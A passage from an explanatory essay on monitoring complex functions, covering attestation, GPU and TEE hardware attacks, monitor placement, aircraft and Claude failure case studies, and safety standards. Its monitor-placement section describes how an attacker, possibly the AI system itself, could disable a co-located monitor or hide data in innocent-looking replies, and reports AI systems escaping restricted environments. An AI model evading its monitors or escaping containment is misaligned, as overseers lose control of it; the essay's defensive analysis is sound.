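Another computer, the verifier, requests a report by sending a random number. The security chip signs this number and the register's value with a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and uses the random number to rule out an old report. Finally, it compares the register with reference values, which are the measurements of the software the operator has approved. If all the checks pass, the operator can give the machine work or send it secret data.

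A matching report shows that a genuine device loaded the approved programs. Checking for a match helps against an attacker who replaces the firmware, and also reveals machines that somebody forgot to update.

But the approved programs may be faulty. GPUBreach exploited weaknesses in NVIDIA's genuine driver, so the driver's measurement would have matched the reference value. Thompson's argument also applies. If a manufacturer builds its firmware with a compiler altered to insert a backdoor, it calculates the reference value from firmware that already contains the backdoor.

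The report also describes the programs as they were when loaded, and Rowhammer changes memory afterwards. If an attacker altered the matrix library an hour after the machine had started, a new report would contain the same measurements as before, because nothing measures the library again. The same gap between check and use let the altered command reach the elbow motor. Repeating the measurements while the machine runs would narrow the gap, but the program that repeats them needs memory that the attacker can't reach.

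A measurement also does not cover the circuits. An accelerator with a few extra transistors loads the same firmware and produces the same report as one without them.

### Attackers with access to the machine

Attestation also matters to customers who rent a server and don't fully trust its owner. Intel and AMD sell processors that can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the area's memory, and the customer can use attestation to check that the protection is active. Some NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a similar feature.

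In the autumn of 2025, researchers broke these protections with three attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three needed physical access to the server, plus equipment costing about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for the others. WireTap and TEE.fail obtained keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for a machine that has no protection, and the verifier can't tell that report from a real one.

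Intel and AMD replied that such attacks are outside their threat models, the lists of attackers that a product is meant to withstand. They promise to protect against other software on the server, including the server owner's, but not against someone who attaches equipment to the memory.

How much a physical attack matters depends on who has access to the hardware. A company that runs its models in its own locked building can treat such an attack as a matter of building security. A customer who relies on attestation because the server's owner might be dishonest has a more serious problem, since the owner can open the case. A government that wants to verify what another country's data centre is running has the same problem.

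### Where to put the monitor

A filter that runs on the server's main processor is protected from a GPU that miscalculates, but not from an attacker who uses the GPU to gain root access to the server. That attacker can switch the filter off, edit its list of forbidden content or send replies around it, and the server can still report that the filter is healthy. The filter then no longer meets Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof, however carefully engineers have verified its code.

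Watchdogs don't help here, because an attacker can keep the regular signal going. The changing test questions in the E-Gas scheme detect only a processor that can't calculate correctly. A processor that an attacker controls can answer them correctly and still send the wrong commands to the engine. A hypervisor might contain the attack, but the GPUBreach paper does not focus on GPUs divided between virtual machines, so it leaves open how well a hypervisor would work.

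A monitor on a separate machine keeps its own memory, code and limits, and the attacks on GPUs described here do not extend to other computers on the network. But an attacker may be able to take over both machines if administrators use the same password for them, or if customers can also run programs on the monitor's GPU.

The monitor's information also has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If the monitor reads a log that the server writes, the attacker can send a harmless log and do something else. Routing every reply through the monitoring machine is safer, because the monitor then sees exactly what the user would receive and can hold it back. This works only if the server has no other way to send data out. For example, an attacker could bypass the monitor through a second network connection set up for maintenance.

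Even a well-placed monitor can check only what passes through it. It can stop a reply that contains private data in plain text, but an attacker who controls the server could hide the same data in the wording of innocent-looking replies. And if a backdoor makes the model recommend a wrong but plausible dose, the error is as hard for the monitor to catch as an ordinary mistake.

In some AI systems, the attacker could be the complex function itself, which may run on the same host as the monitor meant to restrain it. The Rowhammer attacks need only permission to run programs on the GPU, which many developers give to AI agents that write and test their own code. The Next Web points to two cases in the summer of 2026 in which AI systems broke out of the restricted environments meant to contain them, though neither needed a hardware flaw.

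The robot arm is easier to protect, because a current limiter that runs no software prevents the elbow motor from drawing more than 5 amperes, no matter who controls the computer. The attacker can still move the arm in any way that keeps the elbow motor within that limit.

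## What have failures in service shown?

Accidental faults also get past monitors in everyday use. Three cases have detailed public accounts: a sudden dive by an Airbus A330 off Western Australia in 2008, a shorter dive by an Airbus A320 over the Gulf of Mexico in 2025, and a month of degraded answers from the Claude language models in 2025. The flight controls of the two aircraft contain no machine learning, but they are useful examples because Airbus had built several layers of monitoring into them and independent agencies investigate their failures.

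### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on its three-year investigation, traces the dive to one of the aircraft's three sensor computers, which measure airspeed, altitude, movement and the angle at which the air meets the wings (the angle of attack).

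Two minutes before the dive, one sensor computer began to send brief false values, or spikes, among its correct ones. It probably mislabelled some values, so an altitude, for example, could arrive marked as an angle. The computer's built-in tests flagged most of its data on the aircraft's movement as invalid, but passed the false angles as valid because no test covered this type of error.

The ATSB could not establish why the computer mixed up its data. Investigators judged a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference each unlikely. They did not have enough evidence to say whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip. Their best explanation is that a rare event triggered a hardware weakness in a few units. The same unit had sent spikes in 2006, and a different one did so in December 2008. No other case is known in 128 million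 hours of operation. The faulty unit stored no record of the fault and worked normally after a restart.

The aircraft's flight-control computers had a filter for false sensor values. They received the angle of attack from all three sensor computers and compared the values 25 times a second. For most measurements they used the middle value of the three, so one wrong value did no harm. Airbus did not use this method for the angle of attack, because two of the three sensors are close together on the right side of the aircraft. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, and the middle value is then wrong even though the left sensor is correct.

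The flight-control computers therefore used the average of sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right. Three rules protected this average:

- If any sensor differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, the computers ignored it for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much even briefly, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- At other times, the computers limited how fast the average could change.

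After 1.2 seconds the computers needed a new reading, because the stored one could be badly out of date in a fast manoeuvre. They accepted this reading without comparing the sensors and without limiting the change. A second spike at exactly that moment therefore passed through the filter. Airbus reproduced the dive in a simulation with these values:

| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Angle the computers used |
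|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | normal | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 seconds | a spike of less than a second, then normal | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | second spike, 50.6° | 26° |
| After 1.6 seconds | normal | falling gradually from 26° |

The 26° is the average of 50.6° from sensor 1 and the correct 2.3° from sensor 2. The limit on the rate of change then made things worse by slowing the return to the correct value.

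An angle of 26° would mean the wings were about to lose lift, so the computers pushed the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on this. A larger spike would have caused a weaker dive, because an average above 30° would have made the computers change to a simpler mode that lacks one of the two functions that pushed the nose down.

The aircraft had another monitor inside each flight-control computer, where one channel calculated commands and a second checked them. The channels had their own processors, memory and power supplies, and different teams wrote their software. But both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels accepted the spike. Their results differed only because they read the sensors at slightly different times. About two seconds after the dive began, this difference made the first computer stop controlling the elevators, the tail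 surfaces that raise and lower the nose.

The computer that took over had the same filter, and a second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes after the first. By then so many computers had reported faults that the system changed to the simpler mode, which would have weakened any further dive.

The aircraft lost only 690 feet of altitude in the first dive, but the dive threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The pilots diverted to Learmonth and landed 50 minutes later.

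Airbus introduced the gap in the filter while trying to improve it. During a test flight in December 1991, an earlier version had rejected the correct sensor because the other two were temporarily wrong, so Airbus redesigned the filter and added the 1.2-second memory. In its safety assessment, Airbus listed a dive that the pilots couldn't counteract, but identified only one way for false angles to cause it, which was for two sensor computers to fail at the same time. The sensor computer's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes among the possible failures. The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the gap by checking every type of input in each of the filter's modes, especially when the filter switched between them.

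Eight days after the accident, Airbus told pilots to switch off any sensor computer that showed similar symptoms. It then changed the filter, which it could do without knowing what had gone wrong inside the sensor computer. According to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the new version removes the 1.2-second memory and adds a check for values that keep jumping. If a sensor fails this check, the flight control computers ignore it for the rest of the flight. All of Qantas's A330s had the new software by November 2009.

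### The Airbus A320 in 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped for four or five seconds. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from France's air accident agency (BEA), reports that this probably happened as control passed from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers control the aircraft's pitch and roll.

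Airbus suspects that radiation corrupted data in an ELAC. Radiation usually leaves no lasting damage, so the chip may pass every later test. Airbus alerted airlines to a weakness in one type of ELAC when it ran software version L104 (alert reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*). In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command, according to an Airbus statement quoted by AirInsight.

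Much less is publicly known about the monitors in this case than in the Qantas case. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive, so at least one part of the system responded to the aircraft's movement. The change of computer may mean that a check had already found a fault in one ELAC. The change may also have caused or prolonged the disturbance.

FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding* reports that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The pilots diverted to Tampa.

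In late November, European and US regulators ordered airlines to modify the affected aircraft. Most could be restored to the previous software version, which American Airlines expected to take about two hours per aircraft (Castanet, *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320 after plane has sudden altitude*). The problem potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft. Roughly 1,000 of these were older and could not be fixed so simply (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident*). Airbus soon said that fewer than 100 still needed the modification (FLYING, *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*).

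The previous software runs on the same type of ELAC, so reverting to it does not stop particles from flipping bits. If Airbus's explanation is correct, the older version presumably detects corrupted data or limits its effect in a way that L104 did not. In its preliminary report of January 2026, the NTSB also mentions Airbus's concern that the design of the ELAC software may have contributed.

No official finding has confirmed that radiation was responsible, and critics dispute that the Sun was the source. Visual Approach, an aviation newsletter, found no unusual solar radiation on 30 October or in the days before. It also notes that a strong solar storm from 11 to 13 November, before airlines had replaced L104, caused no known problems on A320s. *Last Year’s Monster Solar Storm Gave a Transatlantic Flight a 43% Radiation* (Lee, 2026) describes the eruption of 11 November as the source of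 the largest event of its kind in almost 20 years.

The quiet Sun on 30 October is good evidence against a solar storm, but the trouble-free days in November are much weaker evidence. If the fault normally occurs about once a year across the whole fleet, and the storm made it ten times as likely for three days, the chance of another case in those days would still have been only about 8%.

Asianet Newsable reports that radiation experts suspect a cosmic ray instead, a particle from outside the solar system. Cosmic rays reach aircraft all the time, so this explanation would not require a solar storm. The source of the radiation makes no difference to the software repair, but it matters for operations. Nautilus' *Extreme Space Weather Could Delay Your Next Flight* reports that researchers at the University of Surrey have proposed a radiation scale to help airlines decide when to ground or reroute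 flights. Such a scale could help during a solar storm but not against a single cosmic ray on a quiet day.

### Claude's degraded answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude received noticeably worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), in which the developer of Claude explains what happened, describes three overlapping faults:

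| Fault | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | from 5 August, main fix on 4 September | worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong configuration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips | 25 August to 2 September | stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in program code |
| Error in the compiler for TPUs | from 25 or 26 August, removed between 4 and 12 September | the most probable next token sometimes dropped out |

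The compiler error had been there for longer, but another repair had hidden it. To choose the next token, Claude's software first finds the most probable candidates. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from these candidates. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround for the cases they had seen.

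In August 2025 the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they no longer thought necessary. Without it, a different error appeared. To save time, the software used an approximate search for the best candidates. The compiler sometimes mistranslated this search, which then returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The error also depended on which operations ran before and after the search, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same search gave correct results on ordinary processors.

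Anthropic monitored Claude mainly with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also made spot checks and tried changes on a small group of users first. These methods did not detect the decline that users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change the final result.

The test scores also varied too much from run to run. Suppose a healthy model answers 80% of 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly. Its score will typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points by chance. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, the score would have fallen by only 0.64 points. A test would need about 35,000 questions for that drop to be three times the chance variation.

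Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed requests made the routing fault much worse. Complaints rose sharply, but the engineers did not immediately connect them to the change.

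In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much harm the bad answers did to users.

Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one, which makes the model slightly slower, and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix. It also developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and announced that it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. A test sent directly to a healthy server cannot detect that other requests are going to the wrong server.

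The company also added a check for unexpected characters, which it runs when it releases new software. It does not describe the check as a filter on live replies, which would need to allow for users who write in English and want a Thai translation. Unlike the ATSB's report, this account comes from the company whose systems failed, and no independent agency investigated.

### Sight, rules and time

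The monitors in the three cases failed in different ways, by missing the fault's effect, lacking a rule for it or reacting too late:

| Monitor | Could it detect the effect? | Did it have a suitable rule? | Did it react in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A330 sensor filter | yes | not at the end of the 1.2 seconds | not applicable, as it raised no objection |
| A330 comparison of channels | only through small timing differences | only for disagreements | no |
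| A320 autopilot | yes, from the aircraft's movement | yes | no, people had already been hurt |
| Tests of Claude | rarely | not for stray characters | no, the faults lasted for days or weeks |

The A330's filter had the data it needed to reject the spike, since the other two sensors were sending correct values. It failed because its designers had left out the comparison with those values for a single reading. Extra hardware would not have helped, because every flight-control computer that could have taken over used the same filter.

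A rule based on physics might have covered a failure that nobody had predicted. An airliner in level flight cannot change its angle of attack from 2° to 50° in 1/25 of a second, whatever is wrong with its sensors. The ATSB mentions several checks of this kind that would have prevented the dive or made it less severe, such as limiting how fast each sensor's value may change or comparing the value with the aircraft's pitch. It also warns that every added check makes the system more complex and can introduce errors, as the 1.2-second memory did.

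The main problem for the A320's autopilot was time because, like a sensor on the robot arm, it could react only to movement that had already begun. An unbelted passenger can hit the ceiling in less time than the autopilot took to correct the dive. A check on the elevator command could have acted earlier if it did not rely on the same corrupted data.

Claude's replies had no such physical deadline, so software could have held back one with stray characters before the user saw it. The compiler error was harder to detect because a sentence usually stays readable when the best token is dropped. Comparing TPU results with those from ordinary processors would have exposed the error only if the engineers had tried the right model with the right number of simultaneous requests.

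### How often do monitors succeed?

These cases became public because monitors failed and people noticed. When a filter blocks a false value, the flight continues and usually nobody writes a report, so a collection of failures cannot show how often monitors succeed.

The Qantas investigation is unusual in also showing when the filter worked. The faulty sensor computer sent many spikes of false angle data during the flight, and the filter blocked almost all of them. In 2006 the same unit had set off false stall warnings for half an hour, with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. The spikes of December 2008 didn't cause a dive either. The filter therefore stopped nearly all the spikes but still failed on one of the three flights with this fault.

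The ATSB reports that this was the only such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and the closely related A340s, a rate it considers acceptable for an event of this severity under the certification rules. But with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 5 million hours and one in a billion, if such dives occur at random.

None of these figures applies to a monitor for a neural network. The A330's filter compared three measurements of the same angle, but a monitor usually has nothing equivalent to compare a chatbot's answer with. The Claude case is closer, but its faults affected many users for days. A chip that causes one person to get a plausible wrong answer once a month would probably not lead to a cluster of complaints or an investigation.

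## What do safety standards ask for when a part cannot be inspected?

Airbus repaired the A330's filter without learning what had gone wrong inside the sensor computer. Engineers often know as little about the parts they buy, because chip makers and software suppliers rarely reveal their designs. Safety standards set out what other evidence engineers must collect when they cannot inspect a design.

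### The aviation practice for bounding behaviour

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21) in 2021. The practice is mainly for drones and covers aircraft in which a monitor limits a complex function. That function may use ordinary commercial hardware and software, such as a car part whose source code the aircraft's builder can't obtain. Designers use the practice to derive requirements for the monitor, the switch and the backup function. They write these requirements into the aircraft's specification and verify that the aircraft meets them.

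ASTM's *Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021) excludes "aspects of hardware/software integration" in clause 1.4, which designers are to consider separately. Its marked-up comparison with the 2017 edition shows that this clause is new, and that the definition of a complex function was widened from a software function or algorithm to any combination of software and hardware. A faulty AI chip can therefore be part of what the monitor is supposed to bound, but designers need a separate process to determine whether the fault can also affect the monitor.

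Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres. Its manufacturer shows that the monitor detects a climb early enough and that the backup function then brings the drone down. If the neural network and the monitor run on the same board, and a faulty driver can freeze both, the drone may still climb past 120 metres. The manufacturer therefore needs separate evidence about the board to show that the drone's height is bounded, and a customer should ask for it.

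In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that revised the practice, divide the complex function's intended use into operating points so that designers can establish where the bound holds. At each point, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a backup function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. Where either can't, designers must fill the gap or forbid operation. The paper's example dimensions for these points are speed, control authority, field of view and sensor range. They don't include the condition of the processor, though a designer could add it.

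### How independent must the monitor be?

NASA's 2023 recommendations are stricter about shared failures. Brat and Pai recommend that no condition that makes the watched system fail should also disable the monitor or the backup function. Taken literally, this rules out a shared power supply or operating system whose failure would stop the watched system along with its monitor or backup.

A related but weaker recommendation is that the monitor be independent of the watched system "to the extent possible". Complete independence is unrealistic because the monitor has to observe the system and usually acts through the same motors. Brat and Pai therefore also want designers to identify and manage every dependency between the two. But they don't define what counts as possible, so a manufacturer could argue that a second chip is too heavy or too expensive. The recommendations are preliminary and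 not binding.

NASA and ASTM also disagree about whether a complex function that has a monitor still needs its own assurance, meaning evidence that engineers developed it carefully enough. Aviation has five levels of rigour for assurance, from A (failure could be catastrophic) to E (failure has no effect on safety). According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if the complex function would have needed level A without a monitor, the monitor and the backup function need level A instead.

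ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring the complex function during design. Brat and Pai reject this, arguing that manufacturers must show that the whole system is safe and that careful development of the complex function adds protection against unforeseen interactions. They also point out that ASTM tells designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poor complex function, and argue that engineers need the usual assurance work to determine whether a function is poor.

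Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) write in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that, under current processes, an AI function still needs to meet at least level C even if its monitor meets level A. The monitor must also detect all of the AI function's failures correctly in all operating conditions, and none of those failures may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think that separating the monitor from the AI function could achieve the last condition, but they doubt that AI functions can meet the others. Designers may take the reduction from A to C only once, so they can't claim it for the whole aircraft system and again for a function within it. Pai co-wrote both this paper and the NASA recommendations, so they are not independent opinions.

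Nagarajan and colleagues describe a compromise in which designers get partial credit for any assurance work they have done on the complex function.

Whether the monitor can replace assurance of the AI function affects whether anyone has to examine the chip. US guidance on commercial chips covers functions at levels A to C. If the AI function needs level C, the function's manufacturer has to meet at least some of that guidance for the processor. If the monitor replaces this assurance, the processor can be an unexamined commercial part. Using an unexamined processor is easier to defend when the monitor has its own chip, power supply and sensors.

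### Commercial chips in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts that aircraft builders can't inspect most chips. The FAA's *AC 20-152A* (2022) notes that design data is usually unavailable and that testing every configuration of a complex chip is impractical. The FAA classifies any chip with several processor cores or graphics processing as complex. Engineers could once test the connections between separate chips, but many of these connections are now inside a single chip.

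The guidance therefore concentrates on information that a builder can obtain and on the way the builder uses the chip. The builder has to:

- check the manufacturer's list of known design errors and show how the aircraft copes with the relevant ones;
- identify how the functions in use can fail, including failures that affect several functions at once, and pass this on to the aircraft's safety assessment;
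- show, for functions at levels A and B, that unused parts of the chip can't disturb the used ones;
- plan, also for levels A and B, for an accidental change to a critical setting.

The last point covers some faults below the monitor. For example, if a flipped bit changed a processor's clock-speed setting, the program might miss its deadlines even though its code was intact. The list of known errors is less useful against a defect the manufacturer hasn't found, or one that affects only a single chip.

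For multi-core processors, the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) adds a check for interference. Two programs on different cores may compete for the same memory even if they exchange no data, and this can make one finish too late. The builder must find all such shared resources and test the programs under the worst conditions. If the chip keeps programs in properly separated partitions, the builder may test each program alone. The separation must contain failures in hardware that only one partition uses, but it need not contain failures in shared hardware, such as a common clock.

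For levels A and B, the builder must therefore also detect and handle failures of the chip as a whole. The FAA suggests a "safety net" outside the chip, designed on the assumption that the chip will misbehave and able to work whatever the cause. This is runtime assurance under another name, but the FAA also accepts other solutions.

The guidance exempts graphics processors from the interference checks if they work under another core's control and share no memory with it. Many small AI computers don't clearly qualify, because their graphics and main processors use the same memory.

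Each document describes one acceptable way to comply with the safety regulations, but a builder may propose another. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has counterparts to both, including *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*.

For the safety assessment, ASTM refers designers to ARP4754A, a system-level industry guideline, among others. Research published by the FAA found that ARP4754A gives too little help with assuring commercial parts, though separate hardware guidance does cover them. Some smaller aircraft are exempt from development assurance altogether, and in *WK98413* (2026) ASTM records regulators' concern that complex technology is now appearing in these aircraft.

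### Safety manuals and service records

Carmakers and machine builders use similar methods. The main standards are ISO 26262 for road vehicles (second edition, 2018) and IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general (second edition, 2010).

A chip maker usually doesn't know which car or machine will contain its chip. ISO 26262 lets it develop the chip for an assumed use and list its assumptions in a safety manual. The customer must check that those assumptions are true of its own product. Suppose the manual lists two assumptions, that the customer runs a self-test every 100 milliseconds and that a separate watchdog can cut the power. If a motor can injure someone within 50 milliseconds of a fault, the self-test may find the fault too late. The customer can discover this without seeing the chip's design, but only by reading the manual and comparing the two times.

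Service history can replace some of the missing development evidence. For the strictest of ISO 26262's four levels, D, the rate of dangerous incidents must be below one in a billion hours. If a part has run for *T* hours without an incident, engineers can be 70% confident that its true rate is no higher than

−ln(0.3) / *T* ≈ 1.2 / *T*

They therefore need about 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars that each run for an hour a day would take more than three years to reach that total. The record counts only for the same design in a similar use, so it helps little with a new AI chip or a driver that changes every few months. It also omits many cases of silent data corruption, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and traced to the part.

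When a system contains several parts, engineers have to analyse dependent failures, in which a shared cause could disable two parts or a fault could spread from one part to another. ISO 26262 uses the term "freedom from interference" when no failure can spread in a way that breaks a safety requirement. A program can interfere by taking too much processor time, overwriting another program's memory or sending it false data. Memory protection prevents much of this, but it doesn't stop a weak power supply from affecting both programs.

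Dissimilar channels, such as two processors of different designs, protect against a design error in either one. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a strict safety requirement between two channels that each meet a lower integrity level, if the channels are independent enough. However, the channels can still share an error in the specification, like the two channels on the A330.

### Diagnostic coverage

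Many chips also test themselves while they run. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous hardware failures that these tests detect. If λ is the rate of dangerous failures and *C* the coverage, the rate of undetected dangerous failures is

λᵤ = (1 − *C*) λ

A part with 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours and 99% coverage has 10 undetected failures per billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. This one part would use up the whole allowance for level D, where ISO 26262 gives a target of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour for all the hardware behind a safety requirement, such as "the car must not steer by itself".

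The result depends heavily on the coverage figure. The last column below assumes a million cars that each run for an hour a day:

| Diagnostic coverage | Undetected dangerous failures per billion hours | Undetected dangerous failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 10 | 4 |
| 98% | 20 | 7 |
| 90% | 100 | 37 |
| 60% | 400 | 146 |

If the true coverage is 98% instead of 99%, the number of undetected failures doubles. A customer usually can't measure such a difference, because they have neither the chip's design nor enough broken chips. The vendor calculates the figure by simulating faults in the design, or takes it from a table of typical values for each kind of test.

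The coverage figure also depends on which faults the vendor counts. Suppose the faults on the vendor's list cause 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours, and its tests detect 990 of them. If slow circuits, which are not on the list, cause another 100 and the tests miss them all, 110 failures per billion hours go undetected instead of 10. The true coverage is then 90%, although the vendor correctly calculated 99% from its list.

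*An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026), a master's thesis written with Volvo, shows how engineers estimate coverage in practice. Wen and Tan built a prototype emergency stop for autonomous vehicles in confined areas such as ports and mines. Two different processors on one chip read the stop button separately and check each other. Each processor also keeps two copies of its changing data, checks its fixed memory with a checksum, tests its own calculations and has a watchdog.

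The thesis estimates coverage at 96% for one channel and 93% for the other, using a simplified method from ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls. The standard classes everything from 90% to just under 99% as "medium", although the share of failures that go undetected varies almost tenfold within that range. For each channel, the thesis uses a figure of 100 years between dangerous failures, the most the method allows. At that rate, a channel has about 1,140 dangerous failures per billion hours, of which about 46 would go undetected at 96% coverage and 80 at 93%.

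Wen and Tan injected faults through a serial interface to check that each self-test triggers the right response. This is evidence that the responses work, but it can't show that the tests would detect 96% of the faults that occur in a real chip. Both channels are also on the same piece of silicon. The standard addresses common-cause failures with a checklist, on which the design scored 80 points and needed 65.

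Tests on AI hardware have missed more faults than these percentages suggest. At ByteDance, tests before deployment exposed only a quarter of the faults in defective GPUs. Those GPUs were not made for vehicles, and a test before deployment is not a runtime self-test. Even so, a coverage figure for an AI chip needs evidence from chips that failed in use as well as from simulations.

### AI chips in vehicles and aircraft

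Some AI chips come with much of this evidence. NVIDIA and other companies sell vehicle computers with built-in self-tests, a safety manual and an operating system developed for safety-critical use. In 2020, the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD judged that NVIDIA's Xavier vehicle chip met ISO 26262's level C for random hardware faults and level D for its development process.

Such an assessment applies to particular versions of the hardware and software, used as the manual describes. A carmaker that adds its own numerical library or installs a different driver has to justify the change. The assessment also doesn't show that a neural network on the chip recognises pedestrians.

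ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It addresses wrong outputs from the AI itself, design errors and random hardware faults, so engineers have to consider a misread image and a chip's calculation error together. It supplements ISO 26262 but is not yet a full international standard.

In non-binding guidance on machine learning published in 2024, EASA asks developers to identify every conversion or optimisation of a model after training and check how it affects the model's behaviour. This matters for compilers because a model can pass its tests before compilation and behave differently afterwards. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal guidance on trustworthy AI.

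Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, but sets no maximum failure rate or minimum diagnostic coverage. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as ranking job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars and civil aircraft, which have their own legislation, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it makes new rules under that legislation.

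### AI in data centres

No comparable hardware standard is binding on data-centre AI in general. An operator is allowed to train or run a language model on GPUs without calculating their diagnostic coverage, analysing dependent failures or putting the monitor on separate hardware.

Some duties under the AI Act still apply. If a company uses a model in a data centre to rank job applicants, Article 15 covers the system because of its use, wherever the GPUs are. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. This duty would cover a Rowhammer attack but not a GPU that miscalculates because of a defect.

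This difference is partly reasonable. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does less immediate harm than a wrong steering command, and the software can often check an answer before releasing it. But these reasons are weaker when a model in a data centre controls equipment or runs commands without human approval. An engineer who connected such a model to a robot arm would have to treat the data centre as an untrusted part and put the safety function near the motor.

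### Are there too many assumptions?

The best defence of these standards is that nobody could build a modern aircraft or car without them. A company that insisted on inspecting every transistor, compiler and driver would have to make almost everything itself, and would probably make more mistakes than suppliers whose products have millions of users. According to an FAA handbook, a safety net may also reduce the growing difficulty and cost of assuring complex electronics. SAE International's *Methods to Address Specific Issues Related to COTS Electronic Components* includes the option of designing the system to work reliably even if the commercial part fails.

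Writing assumptions down also lets someone check them. A customer who knows a chip needs a self-test every 100 milliseconds can measure whether the test runs that often. Without the manual, the chip would have the same weakness, but the customer wouldn't know about it.

The objection is that each company may rely on figures that none of its customers can check. A car's safety case can depend on the coverage of a chip, the behaviour of its driver and the separation of its partitions, each of which rests on further assumptions. If a safety case depends on 20 independent assumptions and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is

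0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The chance that at least one assumption is false is therefore about 18%. A false assumption doesn't always cause harm, because another protection may work. But several protections may rely on the same false assumption, for example when a carmaker uses one vendor's fault list to design both the self-tests and the monitor. Several companies can also miss the same gap in a fault list, as happened with the A330's sensor computer.

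Assumptions about a part matter less when the monitor is outside it. A wrong coverage figure for the computer's chip undermines a monitor that runs on the chip, but doesn't weaken a current limiter at the elbow motor.
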